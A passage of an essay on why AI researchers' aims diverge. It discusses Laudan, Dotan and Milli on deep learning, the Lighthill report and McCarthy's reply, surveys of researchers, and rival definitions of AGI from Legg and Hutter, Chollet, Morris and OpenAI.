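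Both kinds of criticism apply to AI. McCarthy gave no test for human-level AI, so a critic could ask how he would know when he had reached it. And if the defenders of the Logic Theory Machine had boasted about its speed until a faster program appeared, they would have contradicted their stated aim.

One objection to Laudan is that an unreachable aim may still be worth having if people can get closer to it. *Critical Comments on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Aims* draws this distinction between reaching an aim and approaching it. The objection seems right, since perfect translation is a sensible aim even though no program will ever translate every sentence perfectly. Suppes, who was sympathetic to Laudan, complained that the book was full of short lists of historical examples and lacked the detailed case studies that Laudan's own view called for. It is therefore hard to say how often scientists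 have changed their aims for the reasons Laudan gives.

Laudan's *Demystifying Underdetermination* also criticises people who treat whatever is logically possible as reasonable. An aim can be unreasonable even though logic does not force anyone to drop it. But several aims may pass every test. The engineer's aim of accurate translation and the psychologist's aim of finding out how learners make mistakes can both be achievable and consistent. Laudan was mostly concerned with the aims of knowledge, such as truth, simplicity and predictive power, so his method is less useful when someone has to compare knowledge about learners with the money a translation service would make.

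### Choosing a type of model

Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, applied these ideas to the rise of deep learning. They use *model-type* to mean a family of models that find patterns in data in a similar way, such as neural networks or decision trees. Researchers committed to a model-type look within it for solutions to the problems it handles badly. They also promote the data, hardware and software it needs. This resembles Kuhn's normal science and Lakatos's research programmes, except that a model-type is not a theory about the world.

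Dotan and Milli argue that such a commitment also affects how researchers compare types of model. In a hypothetical case, model A makes errors 20% of the time and model B 40% when each is trained on a thousand examples. With a million examples, A's error rate falls to 15% and B's to 5%. Which model is better depends on how much data researchers expect to have or think they ought to collect. Deep learning generally behaves like model B, and it improves similarly with more computing power.

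Their main case is ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into a thousand classes. Nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011, and the best error rate in those two years was 25.8%. In 2012 a deep network called AlexNet got 16.4%, about ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up. Many people date the rise of deep learning to this result. But a team led by Jürgen Schmidhuber had won four computer vision contests with deep learning in the previous sixteen months, and those wins had far less effect.

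Dotan and Milli think size was an important part of the difference. The 2010 version of ImageNet had about 1.46 million images, while the main older contest, PASCAL VOC, had 19,737 images in twenty classes. When ImageNet's creators first described it in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before a program could recognise even one well. After 2012, more and more researchers came to believe they could make progress simply by using more data. The computing power used in leading systems had been doubling about every two years, but now began to double about every three and a half months. In their view, ImageNet changed how people measured success as well as which type of model they preferred.

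Dotan and Milli's argument is partly convincing. ImageNet's scoring rule was in place before any deep network entered, and the teams that lost in 2012 had accepted it. By 2014 nearly all entries used deep learning. For sorting photographs, this looks like an ordinary disagreement about the solution, which ended because the contestants shared a criterion. The argument is more convincing about the direction of the whole field. Deep learning did less well at the time on causal and logical reasoning, so researchers who cared most about those had little reason to switch.

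They add that the choice involves social and political values. The need for expensive hardware and huge collections of data favours rich companies. Collecting data about people puts their privacy at risk, and training large models uses a lot of energy. Deciding how much accuracy matters also involves values. A lender in the United States may not refuse loans to single people just because statistics show that they repay less often than married people. A bank that must be able to explain its decisions may prefer a decision tree to a more accurate network. Experiments can measure the energy, the errors and the money, but they can't settle how many extra errors a bank should accept to make its decisions understandable.

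### Is AI pre-paradigmatic?

AI in some ways resembles a field that has not yet settled on its first paradigm. Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, observes that early researchers had no shared conception of intelligence and often judged progress within their own research programmes. The sociologists Koch and Peterson call early AI a protoscience. The field still draws on computer science, statistics, psychology, philosophy and other subjects, each with its own standards and aims.

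AI research shows signs of having had several paradigms. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, describes three. Symbolic AI gave researchers programs whose steps they could follow exactly but which worked badly outside narrow settings. Classical statistical learning gave them models simple enough for mathematical guarantees. Deep learning gave them much better performance but a limited understanding of why it works. Each change brought new methods and changed which strengths researchers could expect from their systems. A student learning to train neural networks today absorbs examples, tools and scoring rules in much the way Kuhn described.

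It helps to separate how researchers work from what they work for. The sociologist Richard Whitley drew a similar distinction in the 1980s when he compared scientific fields by their *task uncertainty*, which can be technical or strategic. Technical uncertainty is high when researchers cannot rely on their methods to give clear, repeatable results. Strategic uncertainty is high when they disagree about which problems matter, and a field then tends to split into loosely connected schools. Whitley also distinguished the intellectual organisation of the sciences from their social organisation, and *Social organization of knowledge* points out that the two do not coincide. For example, people in the same department may work on different research problems.

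A field can contain more than one of Whitley's types. Vakkari (2024) applied them to library and information science in *What characterizes LIS as a fragmenting discipline?* He classes research on how people look for information as a "fragmented adhocracy", Whitley's term for a field whose researchers depend little on one another and pursue loosely related problems. He classes information retrieval, which studies how to make computers find documents, as a "technologically integrated bureaucracy", where common techniques hold the work together.

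Much of deep learning seems close to information retrieval in this respect. Its researchers share code, data and scoring rules, although Nguyen notes that two versions of the same algorithm can perform quite differently, so some technical uncertainty remains. They agree much less about what the work is for. AI today therefore has a paradigm for its methods, at least within deep learning, but none that settles its aims.

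AI research may never get a paradigm. Kuhn did not expect every field to develop one, although the term "pre-paradigmatic" suggests that it will. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he was describing natural sciences such as physics and geology. He set medicine, technology and law apart because they exist mainly to meet a social need from outside, and AI is partly a technology. AI also differs from physics because, as Nguyen notes, it creates the things it studies, so each generation of systems gives researchers something new to explain.

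### A difference of degree

A critic can reply that mature sciences also dispute their aims, so AI differs from them only in degree. In the 1930s, for example, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed that quantum mechanics made correct predictions but disagreed about what physics should describe. Einstein thought the theory was incomplete because he wanted physics to describe what exists whether or not anyone measures it. Bohr thought this asked for more than physics could give. Physicists could continue their work without settling the matter, but evidence later helped to narrow the dispute. In 1964 John Bell showed that one natural way of getting what Einstein wanted, in which distant events cannot instantly affect each other, would conflict with some predictions of quantum mechanics. Experiments have since matched the quantum predictions.

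The usual answer is that AI has engineering and social aims as well as scientific ones, and that no experiment can rank them. Bell's work could count against Einstein's hopes because those hopes implied something about how the world behaves. The wish for a cheap translation service, or for a lending program that rejected applicants can understand, implies much less. An experiment may show that either one costs too much or can't be built, but if both are feasible, people still have to decide whether they want them more than a better theory of language.

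Other fields have this kind of disagreement too. Dotan and Milli mention a dispute over golden rice, a crop genetically modified to contain vitamin A. Its supporters and critics could agree about how much vitamin it supplies and still disagree about making poor farmers dependent on Western agricultural products. Medicine has the same difficulty when a treatment lengthens life but makes it more unpleasant. AI is closer to these fields than to physics, and the critic is right that the difference is one of degree. But the degree matters, because the more a field's researchers differ in what they want, the fewer of their disputes experiments can settle. How much AI differs from physics in this respect depends on how far its researchers' aims have diverged.

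## Why researchers' aims diverged, and by how much

In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more applications for AI funding, from so many disciplines that its chairman wanted an outside view of the whole field. He asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician who had never worked in AI. After two months of reading and talking to researchers, Lighthill wrote what became known as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), in which he doubted that AI was one field.

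### The Lighthill report

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories by its long-term aims. Category A (advanced automation) covered machines that replace people at particular jobs, such as reading handwriting, translating or working out a molecule's structure. He judged these like any other automation, by comparing them with what conventional engineering could do. Category C (computer-based studies of the central nervous system) covered models of how people and animals see, remember and use language. Researchers can compare these models with experimental data. He described category B both as a bridge between the two and as building robots. By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that stacked imaginary blocks counted as one.

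Lighthill thought A (advanced automation) and C (computer-based study of the central nervous system) had clear aims but little to do with each other. A was closer to control engineering, and C to psychology and neurobiology, than they were to each other. Without B (building robots), he would have treated them as separate fields with their own funding and departments. On this view, AI was a single field only if B connected A and C, and B was worth funding mainly if it produced something they could use.

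Lighthill concluded that it did not. Researchers had hoped for general methods that would work on many kinds of problem, but these ran into what he called the combinatorial explosion. A program with $n$ options at each of $r$ steps faces $n^r$ possible paths, so ten options at each of ten steps give ten billion. The programs that did well, such as DENDRAL, relied on a great deal of knowledge that people had put in about one subject, and knowledge of mass spectrograms doesn't help a program play chess. Lighthill expected AI to break up over the next 25 years. Researchers in A would move closer to the engineers and those in C to the psychologists, while B would lose prestige and then money.

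The council printed four replies along with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland accepted the categories but wanted B to stand for basic research, which would aim to find out what mechanisms could produce intelligent behaviour. He illustrated the difference with short-term memory, in which people can hold only about seven items. A researcher in C has to build this limit into a model of a person, while a researcher in B can ignore it as an accident of the human brain. Nor does a researcher in B have to find the cheapest way to do a job, however intellectually dull, as a researcher in A does.

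Donald Michie, who had founded an AI group at Edinburgh, compared robots to wind tunnels. He argued that aircraft design and the study of birds are connected by aerodynamics, not by the building of wind tunnels, which are equipment for testing the theory. He admitted that the equivalent theory of intelligence was still primitive. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who mostly sided with Lighthill, thought the case for B was stronger for people who believed in such general principles. He named one, a theorem about searches guided by rules of thumb, and doubted that there was much more to find.

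### McCarthy's answer

McCarthy (1974) replied in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the three categories left out AI's main scientific activity, which was to study information and problem solving independently of applications and of how people or animals do it. He argued that the way to solve a problem depends more on the problem than on the solver. Chess, for example, seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, and both people and machines have to pick out the few things they know that are relevant to a problem. If he was right, problem solving can be studied as a subject that belongs to neither engineering nor psychology.

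McCarthy used chess to show that such a study could produce results. Lighthill and the first chess programmers assumed that the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, mattered most. Experiments showed that the choice of which lines of play to examine mattered even more, because programs usually went wrong by overlooking a line, and less often by misjudging the final position.

He also conceded that AI's contributions to practical applications had mostly been by-products, such as programming languages, and that its contributions to neurophysiology were small and mainly showed that certain theories would not work. He acknowledged that too many papers reported that a computer had done something new without explaining how the program did it. He suspected that nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI because the field was confused about what its approaches, achievements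 and issues were.

McCarthy's reply answers half of Lighthill's case. If AI has "goals of its own", as McCarthy put it, it is unfair to judge B only by what it gave to A and C. But this does not show that B was making progress towards those goals, and Lighthill's doubts about general methods concerned facts, not goals. He thought it unrealistic to expect, within the twentieth century, a general system that could learn from a large store of knowledge, and none appeared in that time. The language models of the 2020s, which handle many subjects without a programmer entering the facts of each one, came too late to refute him, but they support the view that general methods were worth looking for.

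### Recruits from several disciplines

The quarrel over the report also helps explain how aims came to differ so much. Scientists who move into AI bring the tools and standards of their old field, and these can change what they try to do. McCarthy complained that this happened with mathematicians. Statistical decision theory, for example, is useful for telling one class of signals from another. People who applied it to AI came to treat perception as telling things apart, whereas McCarthy thought a machine that could see should be able to describe what was in front of it.

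Two of the replies to Lighthill came from Edinburgh University. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, of its Theoretical Psychology Unit, thought that AI's main justification was that it could help explain human thought. Michie, in another department, emphasised the economic benefits of computers that took over some of the programmer's work and made new applications possible. He also observed that computer scientists ignorant of psychology and psychologists ignorant of computer science both continued to make important contributions. Newcomers to AI could therefore succeed while keeping the standards of their original fields.

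A researcher's training makes some aims more likely but doesn't determine them. Sutherland was an experimental psychologist, yet he defended research done without regard to how people think.

### Programs that are both theories and products

In AI, the same program can be both a theory of how people do something and a product that does it for them, so people with different aims can admire the same work. The aims of physicists and engineers are easier to tell apart, because a theory of gravity is plainly different from a bridge.

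In the early 1970s, Terry Winograd at MIT wrote a program that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. It accepted orders to move the blocks and queried those that were impossible or ambiguous. Lighthill thought it contributed mainly to the psychology of language, which belonged to category C. People who built robots saw it as a robot they could talk to, and some hoped it would revive machine translation, which was in category A. Sutherland claimed it for basic research, because Winograd had relied on programming languages and ideas developed in that field over ten years.

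All of them could praise the program without noticing that they wanted different things from it. The differences appear when someone has to decide what to do next, because the psychologist will want to compare the program with human listeners and the engineer will want it to talk about more than blocks. This source of disagreement seems more peculiar to AI than the others. Medicine also has many disciplines and funders, but a drug is not also a theory of the disease, whereas an AI program can be both a useful tool and a theory of how people think.

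### Funders with their own purposes

A funder needs some standard for comparing applications, and applicants learn to describe their work to fit it. The Science Research Council paid for AI through its Engineering Board, while research on the psychology of thinking came under a committee for biological sciences. Sutherland didn't think basic research belonged under the Engineering Board, and suggested a panel for the study of cognition that would report to the council's Science Board. Michie wanted the Engineering Board to keep the work on machines and the Science Board to take the work on brains. Each arrangement would have had different experts deciding what counted as a good proposal.

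Other funders had different aims. According to Lighthill, the armed forces had an incentive to build machines that could act in hostile environments, and the Japanese government had just announced a £40 million programme to automate factory assembly. Computer manufacturers had funded chess programs because a spectacular win over a good player would help them sell computers. In the United States, the defence research agency ARPA paid for much of the work, and in the 1970s it changed what it was willing to fund.

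A funder can also turn against an aim altogether. According to the introduction to the online edition of the Lighthill papers, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. Funding is weaker evidence of what researchers themselves want, because they can describe the same project as a contribution to industry in one application and to psychology in another.

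### An undefined target

One of Lighthill's examples of successful conventional engineering was an automatic landing system for aircraft. Before certifying it, Britain's Air Registration Board demanded convincing evidence of a failure rate below one in ten million. With a requirement like that, designers who disagree about methods can still settle fairly quickly whether the system is finished.

AI had no such standard, or even an agreed boundary. Longuet-Higgins quoted a council panel that had grouped several subjects under "machine intelligence" because none of them seemed to require the study of human thought or perception. He pointed out that analytical chemistry would qualify too. Needham thought "artificial intelligence" did not refer to anything definite enough to have a coherent policy about. People with very different aims can join a field so loosely defined, and nobody can show that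 any of them is working on the wrong thing.

It also makes it hard to say when a task belongs to AI. Two tasks can both involve landing an aeroplane and differ only in the limits on the solution. McCarthy agreed that nobody needed AI to land on a clear, straight runway with radio signals for guidance. But he thought AI techniques would be necessary to land on an unprepared dirt strip that the machine had to find by sight and that might have cows on it.

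### The AI effect

Once a machine can do a task, people tend to stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. This is called the AI effect, and people often sum it up with a remark credited to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet.

Lighthill gives an early example from chess. The best programs of 1972 played about as well as an experienced member of an English county club. He credited this modest success mainly to the people who had put their knowledge of chess into the evaluation function, and credited the computer only with speed, reliability and obedience. When IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, critics said it relied on brute force and did not really understand the game.

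Researchers with different aims can work together on a task until it is solved. While no program plays chess well, someone who wants a strong chess program and someone who wants to understand intelligence can work side by side. Once a strong program exists, the first has succeeded, but the second may decide that chess didn't require intelligence after all and look for a task that does. Techniques that work also tend to become ordinary engineering, as happened with reading printed text, and the people who use them may then stop thinking of themselves as AI researchers.

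AI researchers often complain that critics raise the standard for intelligence whenever a machine meets it, and some critics probably do. But people can also learn from a machine that a task needs less intelligence than they thought. It takes a skilled pilot to land a large aircraft by hand, yet Sutherland called a system that guides one down a radio beam "totally unintelligent", and few people would object. In recent years, marketing has instead broadened the use of the term "AI", since companies now have good reason to apply it to quite ordinary software.

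This evidence does not show how much each cause contributed. It consists of episodes, many from a single British quarrel, and the causes reinforce one another. Funders, for instance, would have had less room to choose their own target if the field had had a precise one.

### Models and systems in 1990

Researchers' work is easier to count than their aims. Cohen (1991), in *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence*, classified 150 of the 160 papers from AAAI-90, a large AI conference held in 1990. He called a paper model-centred if it dealt with formal models or algorithms, and system-centred if it presented or analysed a whole multi-part system for a complicated task. He counted 104 model-centred papers, 37 system-centred papers and only eight hybrids, with one paper that fitted none of the classes.

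The two groups also differed in their use of examples. Of the model-centred papers, 76% gave either no example or an abstract one, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none can take another. Of the system-centred and hybrid papers, 84% used natural examples (tasks that people really face) or synthetic ones, such as a simulated robot in a changing environment. If the type of paper and the type of example were unrelated, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in ten thousand times.

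Each group neglected something the other did better. Cohen found some kind of analysis in 79% of the model-centred papers but in only 43% of the system-centred ones. Among the papers that reported repeated trials on a task, 91% of the model-centred ones demonstrated how well their technique performed, compared with 36% of the system-centred ones. He thought researchers should combine the two approaches. Few papers of either kind contained a hypothesis or a prediction, only 25 of the 150 in total.

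One person read all the papers, and he left out ten that he did not understand or could not easily classify. Nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the rest the same way, and Cohen acknowledged that the judgements were subjective. The biggest gap, in the choice of examples, would probably survive some misclassified papers. But there are so few hybrids that reclassifying a handful of papers would change their number a lot.

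The larger difficulty is that Cohen measured researchers' methods, not their aims. Someone who proves theorems about a toy puzzle may want to understand reasoning in general or may hope to build better delivery robots, and the paper may not show which. Cohen assumed that researchers shared the goal of developing the science and technology for designing and analysing AI systems, and he blamed the split on differences in method. His figures show that AI researchers worked in two quite separate ways in 1990, but not whether they disagreed deeply or hardly at all about what the work was for.

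### What later surveys asked

Asking researchers directly should be better than guessing from their papers, but it depends on the question. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) put controversial statements to people in natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with human language. They reported the answers of 327 people who had written at least two papers for the field's main publications in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who qualified. Some of the statements mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad, human-like abilities.

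| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | What it asks about |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled-up versions of existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | What will work |
| Some important problems will require representations of language based on linguistic theory | 50% | What will work |
| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | What will work, and what "AGI" means |
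| A model trained only on text could in some sense understand language | 51% | What is possible, and what "understand" means |
| Understanding the possible development, benefits and risks of AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | Aims |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | Either |
| The field focuses too much on performance on benchmarks | 88% | Either |
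| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | Either |

Half of the statements are wholly or partly about what will work or what is possible, and only one is mainly about aims. The last three could be about either. A researcher might object to the focus on benchmarks because high scores are not what she wants, or because she thinks chasing them is a poor way to get good programs. Michael and colleagues also asked whether various lines of research were "on the wrong track", and between 37% and 50% of respondents agreed for each line. One respondent wanted to know whether this meant asking the wrong question or finding the wrong solutions. The survey's wording doesn't distinguish the two, so those who agreed could have been disagreeing with the choice of problem or with the proposed solutions.

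Even the question about AGI's importance is partly factual. Of those who thought AGI should be a priority, 74% also thought that recent work had brought it significantly closer, compared with 37% of the rest. Some of the first group may have considered it a priority only because they expected it soon. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the words as they thought the field should. This was reasonable, since some people would have objected to any definition, but two people who gave opposite answers may have disagreed only about what the word meant.

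Respondents also guessed how their colleagues would answer. On average they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling could solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. So they thought the field was much more evenly divided on this question than it was. On AGI their guesses were close to the actual split.

The sample has clear biases. Americans made up 58% of respondents but 35% of the membership of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey through Twitter. Academics made up 73% of respondents, and 82% of them said that private firms had too much influence over the field, compared with 58% of people in industry. The survey also took place in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Researchers have had good reason since then to change their views about what scaling can do, but their views about what NLP is for may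 have changed less.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran a broader survey for its presidential panel on the future of AI research. The panel had 24 members, according to AIhub's *Report on the Future of AI Research* (2025), and covered 17 topics, from reasoning and agents to evaluation and ethics. The survey got answers from 475 people (AAAI, 2025). About 20% of them were students, 67% gave a university or similar institution as their main affiliation, and 19% worked in corporate research.

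Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. About 170 people (36%) chose the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, presumably those who cared most about it. The first question was how relevant the topic was to their own research. This measures aims more directly than a forecast does, but a topic can be relevant to someone's work as a goal, a tool or an obstacle.

The finding that attracted press attention, reported in Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, was scepticism about current approaches to AGI. This is a view about what will work, and someone could share it whether they long for AGI or think it a waste of time. The panel also had a particular aim, which was to identify the challenges in making AI "more capable and reliable", as quoted by the Computing Community Consortium in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025). A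 researcher who mainly wants to explain the human mind could answer such a survey even though it would not be about the problem she works on.

Højer and colleagues did ask about aims in their survey, but people can choose the same goal and have different standards for reaching it. A better survey would describe a finished piece of work, such as a program that translates perfectly in a way nobody understands, and ask whether the problem is now solved. Respondents would all be told that the program works, so their answers would reveal more about what they had wanted from it.

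## The dispute over what "intelligence" and "AGI" mean

Michael and colleagues left "AGI" undefined in their survey, so some of their respondents' disagreement about AGI may have been only about the word. People have disagreed about the meaning of "intelligence" for much longer. Choosing clearer words could end these disputes if they are only verbal, and would otherwise at least make it easier to see what the disagreement is about.

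### Banning the word

William James described a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, keeping the trunk between them. Whether the man goes round the squirrel depends on what "going round" means. He does if it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to one side, then behind it. Once people see that the phrase has these two meanings, they have nothing left to argue about.

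Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a test for less obvious cases. The parties stop using the disputed word and look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was at least partly about something other than the word. If they don't, it was probably verbal. Chalmers allows an exception for words so basic that no other words can express the disagreement, as might happen with "good" in a language with only one moral term.

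He has a shortcut for questions of the form "What is X?" The parties give each side's definition its own label, such as X1 and X2, and ask whether they still disagree about X1 or X2. The answer can depend on who is arguing. Two philosophers who try this with "free will" may find that they disagree about whether people deserve blame for what they do, while another two may find that they agree about everything.

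Chalmers points out that a verbal dispute can still be serious when a law or contract contains the disputed word. "AGI" may be such a word. According to press reports from December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

### Arguing about how to use a word

Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people who mean different things by a word can still have a real disagreement, because they may disagree about how to use the word. In one of their examples, Oscar and Callie taste the chili they are cooking together, and Oscar says it is spicy while Callie says it isn't. They agree about the taste, but they have to decide whether to add more spice, and cooks tend to stop adding it once everyone calls a dish spicy.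 Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of argument a *metalinguistic negotiation*.

Plunkett and Sundell also discuss a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Nobody disputed how fast he was or which races he had won. On their analysis, the speakers were directly arguing about the word "athlete", but they may have cared about it because they disagreed over whether a horse deserves that sort of praise.

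Marques, in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, objects that metalinguistic negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. This seems right, at least for AI. Two librarians could negotiate over which papers to file under "AGI" without wanting different things from the research, and two researchers could fight over a grant without mentioning AGI. So even after finding that people are negotiating over a word, one still has to find out why they care.

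Gallie (1955), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, gave a reason to expect some arguments over words to go on indefinitely. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, summarises his conditions. The concept must express a value, be complex enough for reasonable people to weigh its parts differently, and stay open to revision. The people who argue over it must know that they disagree, but each must claim to follow the same original example. "Democracy" is a typical case, since hardly anyone wants to give up the word, and people weigh majority rule against the protection of minorities in different ways.

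AGI meets some of Gallie's conditions. Many people regard it as an achievement, and it has several parts, such as the range of tasks a system can do and how fast it learns. The shared example that Gallie requires is harder to find, because researchers do not agree that any AGI exists. The human mind is the obvious candidate, but someone who wants machines to do people's jobs may not care whether the machines resemble people. According to Marossi (2021), Gallie also meant his idea to apply to only a few political concepts, such as democracy and justice. It is safer to call AGI a *contested concept* in a looser sense, meaning that people dispute its correct use because their values or aims differ.

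### Four definitions

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, a position paper by Borhane Blili-Hamelin and fifteen colleagues, lists nineteen definitions of AGI and related ideas. They include Steve Wozniak's question whether a computer could go into an ordinary American home and make a cup of coffee, and Joseph Weizenbaum's view that "intelligence" means nothing until someone specifies a domain of thought and action. The choice of definition affects what researchers would build.

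The most mathematical comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that chooses each action based on everything that has happened so far, and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence. An environment $\mu$ responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could generate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates $\mu$, and $\sum$ means adding up the results for all environments in $E$.

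The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, while one that takes 20 bits has about one in a million. Russell's formula for a rational agent left the environments and performance measure to the designer. Legg and Hutter's formula fixes both in advance, so it looks more neutral than it is. The preference for simple environments and the programming language used to measure description length are both choices.

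No general method exists for calculating $K$, so nobody can work out an agent's exact score. A researcher who accepted the definition would build agents that learn from rewards in any environment, regardless of whether the agents thought like people or did anything useful.

François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it with large amounts of training data or hand-coded knowledge. He proposed judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much practice it had. If two programs start with the same knowledge and come to play a new card game equally well, one after 20 games and the other after ten million, Chollet would consider the first more intelligent.

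The ARC Prize Foundation runs the ARC-AGI tests, which are based on Chollet's approach. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Someone with this aim would build systems that can work out unfamiliar tasks from very little experience, and would not be much impressed by a program that had been trained on the same task a million times.

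Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI in 2023, similar to the levels used for self-driving cars. It rates a system's performance by comparing it with people, and its generality by the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. A "competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one does as well as the top 10%, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The chess computer Deep Blue rated high on performance but was narrow. ChatGPT was general but only "emerging", the lowest level above no AI at all. This definition encourages researchers to raise performance across a wide range of mental tasks, regardless of how the system does them or whether anyone uses it at work.

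OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A company with this aim would build programs that can do whole jobs with little supervision. It would prioritize paid work, so a program that did a firm's accounts would count for more than one that helped someone care for a parent without pay. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues note that the definition does not explicitly require generality. Read literally, it might even allow thousands of narrow programs that each do one job better than people.

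### Chalmers's test applied to AGI

Suppose a company trains a system on recordings of millions of working days. The system does most paid work better than people do, without supervision, but it needs ten thousand games to learn a new card game that a person learns in twenty. It would be AGI by OpenAI's definition but not by Chollet's.

Instead of saying "AGI", the two sides can call a system a *worker* if it meets OpenAI's definition and a *learner* if it meets Chollet's. Everyone can then agree that this system is a worker and not a learner. For some people, that would end the dispute. A mathematician who studies Legg and Hutter's formula and a manager who wants to automate an office may have no interest in what the other is building, in which case they disagree only about the word.

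Other pairs will still disagree, perhaps partly about facts. A supporter of Chollet's definition may say that no system can remain a good worker for long without being a good learner, since jobs change and new ones appear. OpenAI's supporters may reply that the company can simply record more working days. Both sides could check who is right by watching what happens when a job changes, so this is a disagreement about the solution.

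They may also disagree about which kind of system is worth building. One side might want to spend the next billion dollars on making the worker cheaper, and the other on finding out how people learn from so few examples. This is a disagreement about the problem, because they can have it without using the word "AGI" and while agreeing on every fact about the system.

The word "AGI" matters most when people treat AGI as the field's final goal. Once everyone agrees to call a company's system AGI, it becomes harder to argue that the system lacks something important, so people who want research on efficient learning have a practical reason to withhold the name. The dispute over AGI is therefore partly about words, but researchers who agreed on a definition could still disagree about what to do next.

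### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues presented their paper at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each of them worse:

- **Illusion of Consensus:** people share a term and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- **Supercharging Bad Science:** vague concepts lead to vague experiments, which almost any result can seem to support.
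- **Presuming Value-Neutrality:** researchers present a goal as purely technical although it depends on social or ethical choices. Legg and Hutter's formula is one of the paper's examples.
- **Goal Lottery:** a goal catches on because of luck or incentives, without enough scientific, engineering or social merit.
- **Generality Debt:** developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
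- **Normalized Exclusion:** the people a system will affect, and experts from other disciplines, have too little say in the goals.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight things that researchers mean by "generality". These include the number of tasks a system handles, whether it copes with data it never saw in training, and whether its performance surprises people. A system can be general in one sense but not another, so a team that promises "more generality" has not said what it will try to improve.

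They recommend that researchers state their scientific, engineering and social goals much more specifically, pursue many goals instead of one, and give more communities and disciplines a say in choosing them. If the field insists on a single goal, they suggest that it be to support and benefit people.

The warning about a false consensus is convincing. OpenAI's public definition of AGI and the reported profit threshold would reward different work, yet both go by the same name. The paper offers less evidence about how many researchers are misled. Most people who work on AGI have probably heard that it has no agreed definition, and the false consensus may be stronger among investors and journalists.

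It is also hard to tell how far talk of AGI is to blame for bad science. Researchers chase benchmark scores in machine translation and image recognition too, where they seldom need to mention AGI. Showing that such talk makes bad science worse would require comparing similar projects that do and don't use the term, which the paper does not do.

Specific goals aren't always better. The $100 billion profit threshold is more precise than Chollet's definition or Morris's levels, because accountants could check whether a system had earned that much, but it is a poor guide to research. "Supporting and benefiting human beings" is a good aim but at least as vague as AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that people already have well-established ways to check whether a technology meets the needs of patients or customers. Someone still has to decide whose needs to meet before those checks can help.

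### The case for a shared goal

The paper also considers the opposing view, that researchers should keep AGI as their goal and define it better. It acknowledges that Morris and colleagues avoid some of the traps by separating disagreements about goals from those about predictions and risks. But it argues that a single goal for the whole field would still conflict with its recommendation to pursue many goals, and that careful definitions probably can't overcome the hype around the term.

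The vagueness itself can be defended, because people who had to agree on a success criterion before starting might never start. The four organisers of the Dartmouth meeting had different plans and no test for intelligence, but they could all sign the same proposal. Their successors shared programming languages and search techniques that were useful for several aims. A loose goal also gives researchers room to learn what they want, as many did when programs mastered chess.

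History only modestly supports this argument. The Dartmouth workshop gave the field a name, but by McCarthy's account it led to no real joint work. A common goal may have attracted people and money without doing much to coordinate the research. The goal's vagueness became a problem when Lighthill asked what building robots was supposed to achieve, because defenders of the work gave him several different answers.

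Both sides seem right about different decisions. A vague goal does little harm when choosing whom to invite to a conference, and it may bring together researchers who would otherwise not have met. It is a bad basis for deciding whether a project has succeeded or a contract has ended, because the answer depends on the part of the goal that nobody defined.

### Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?

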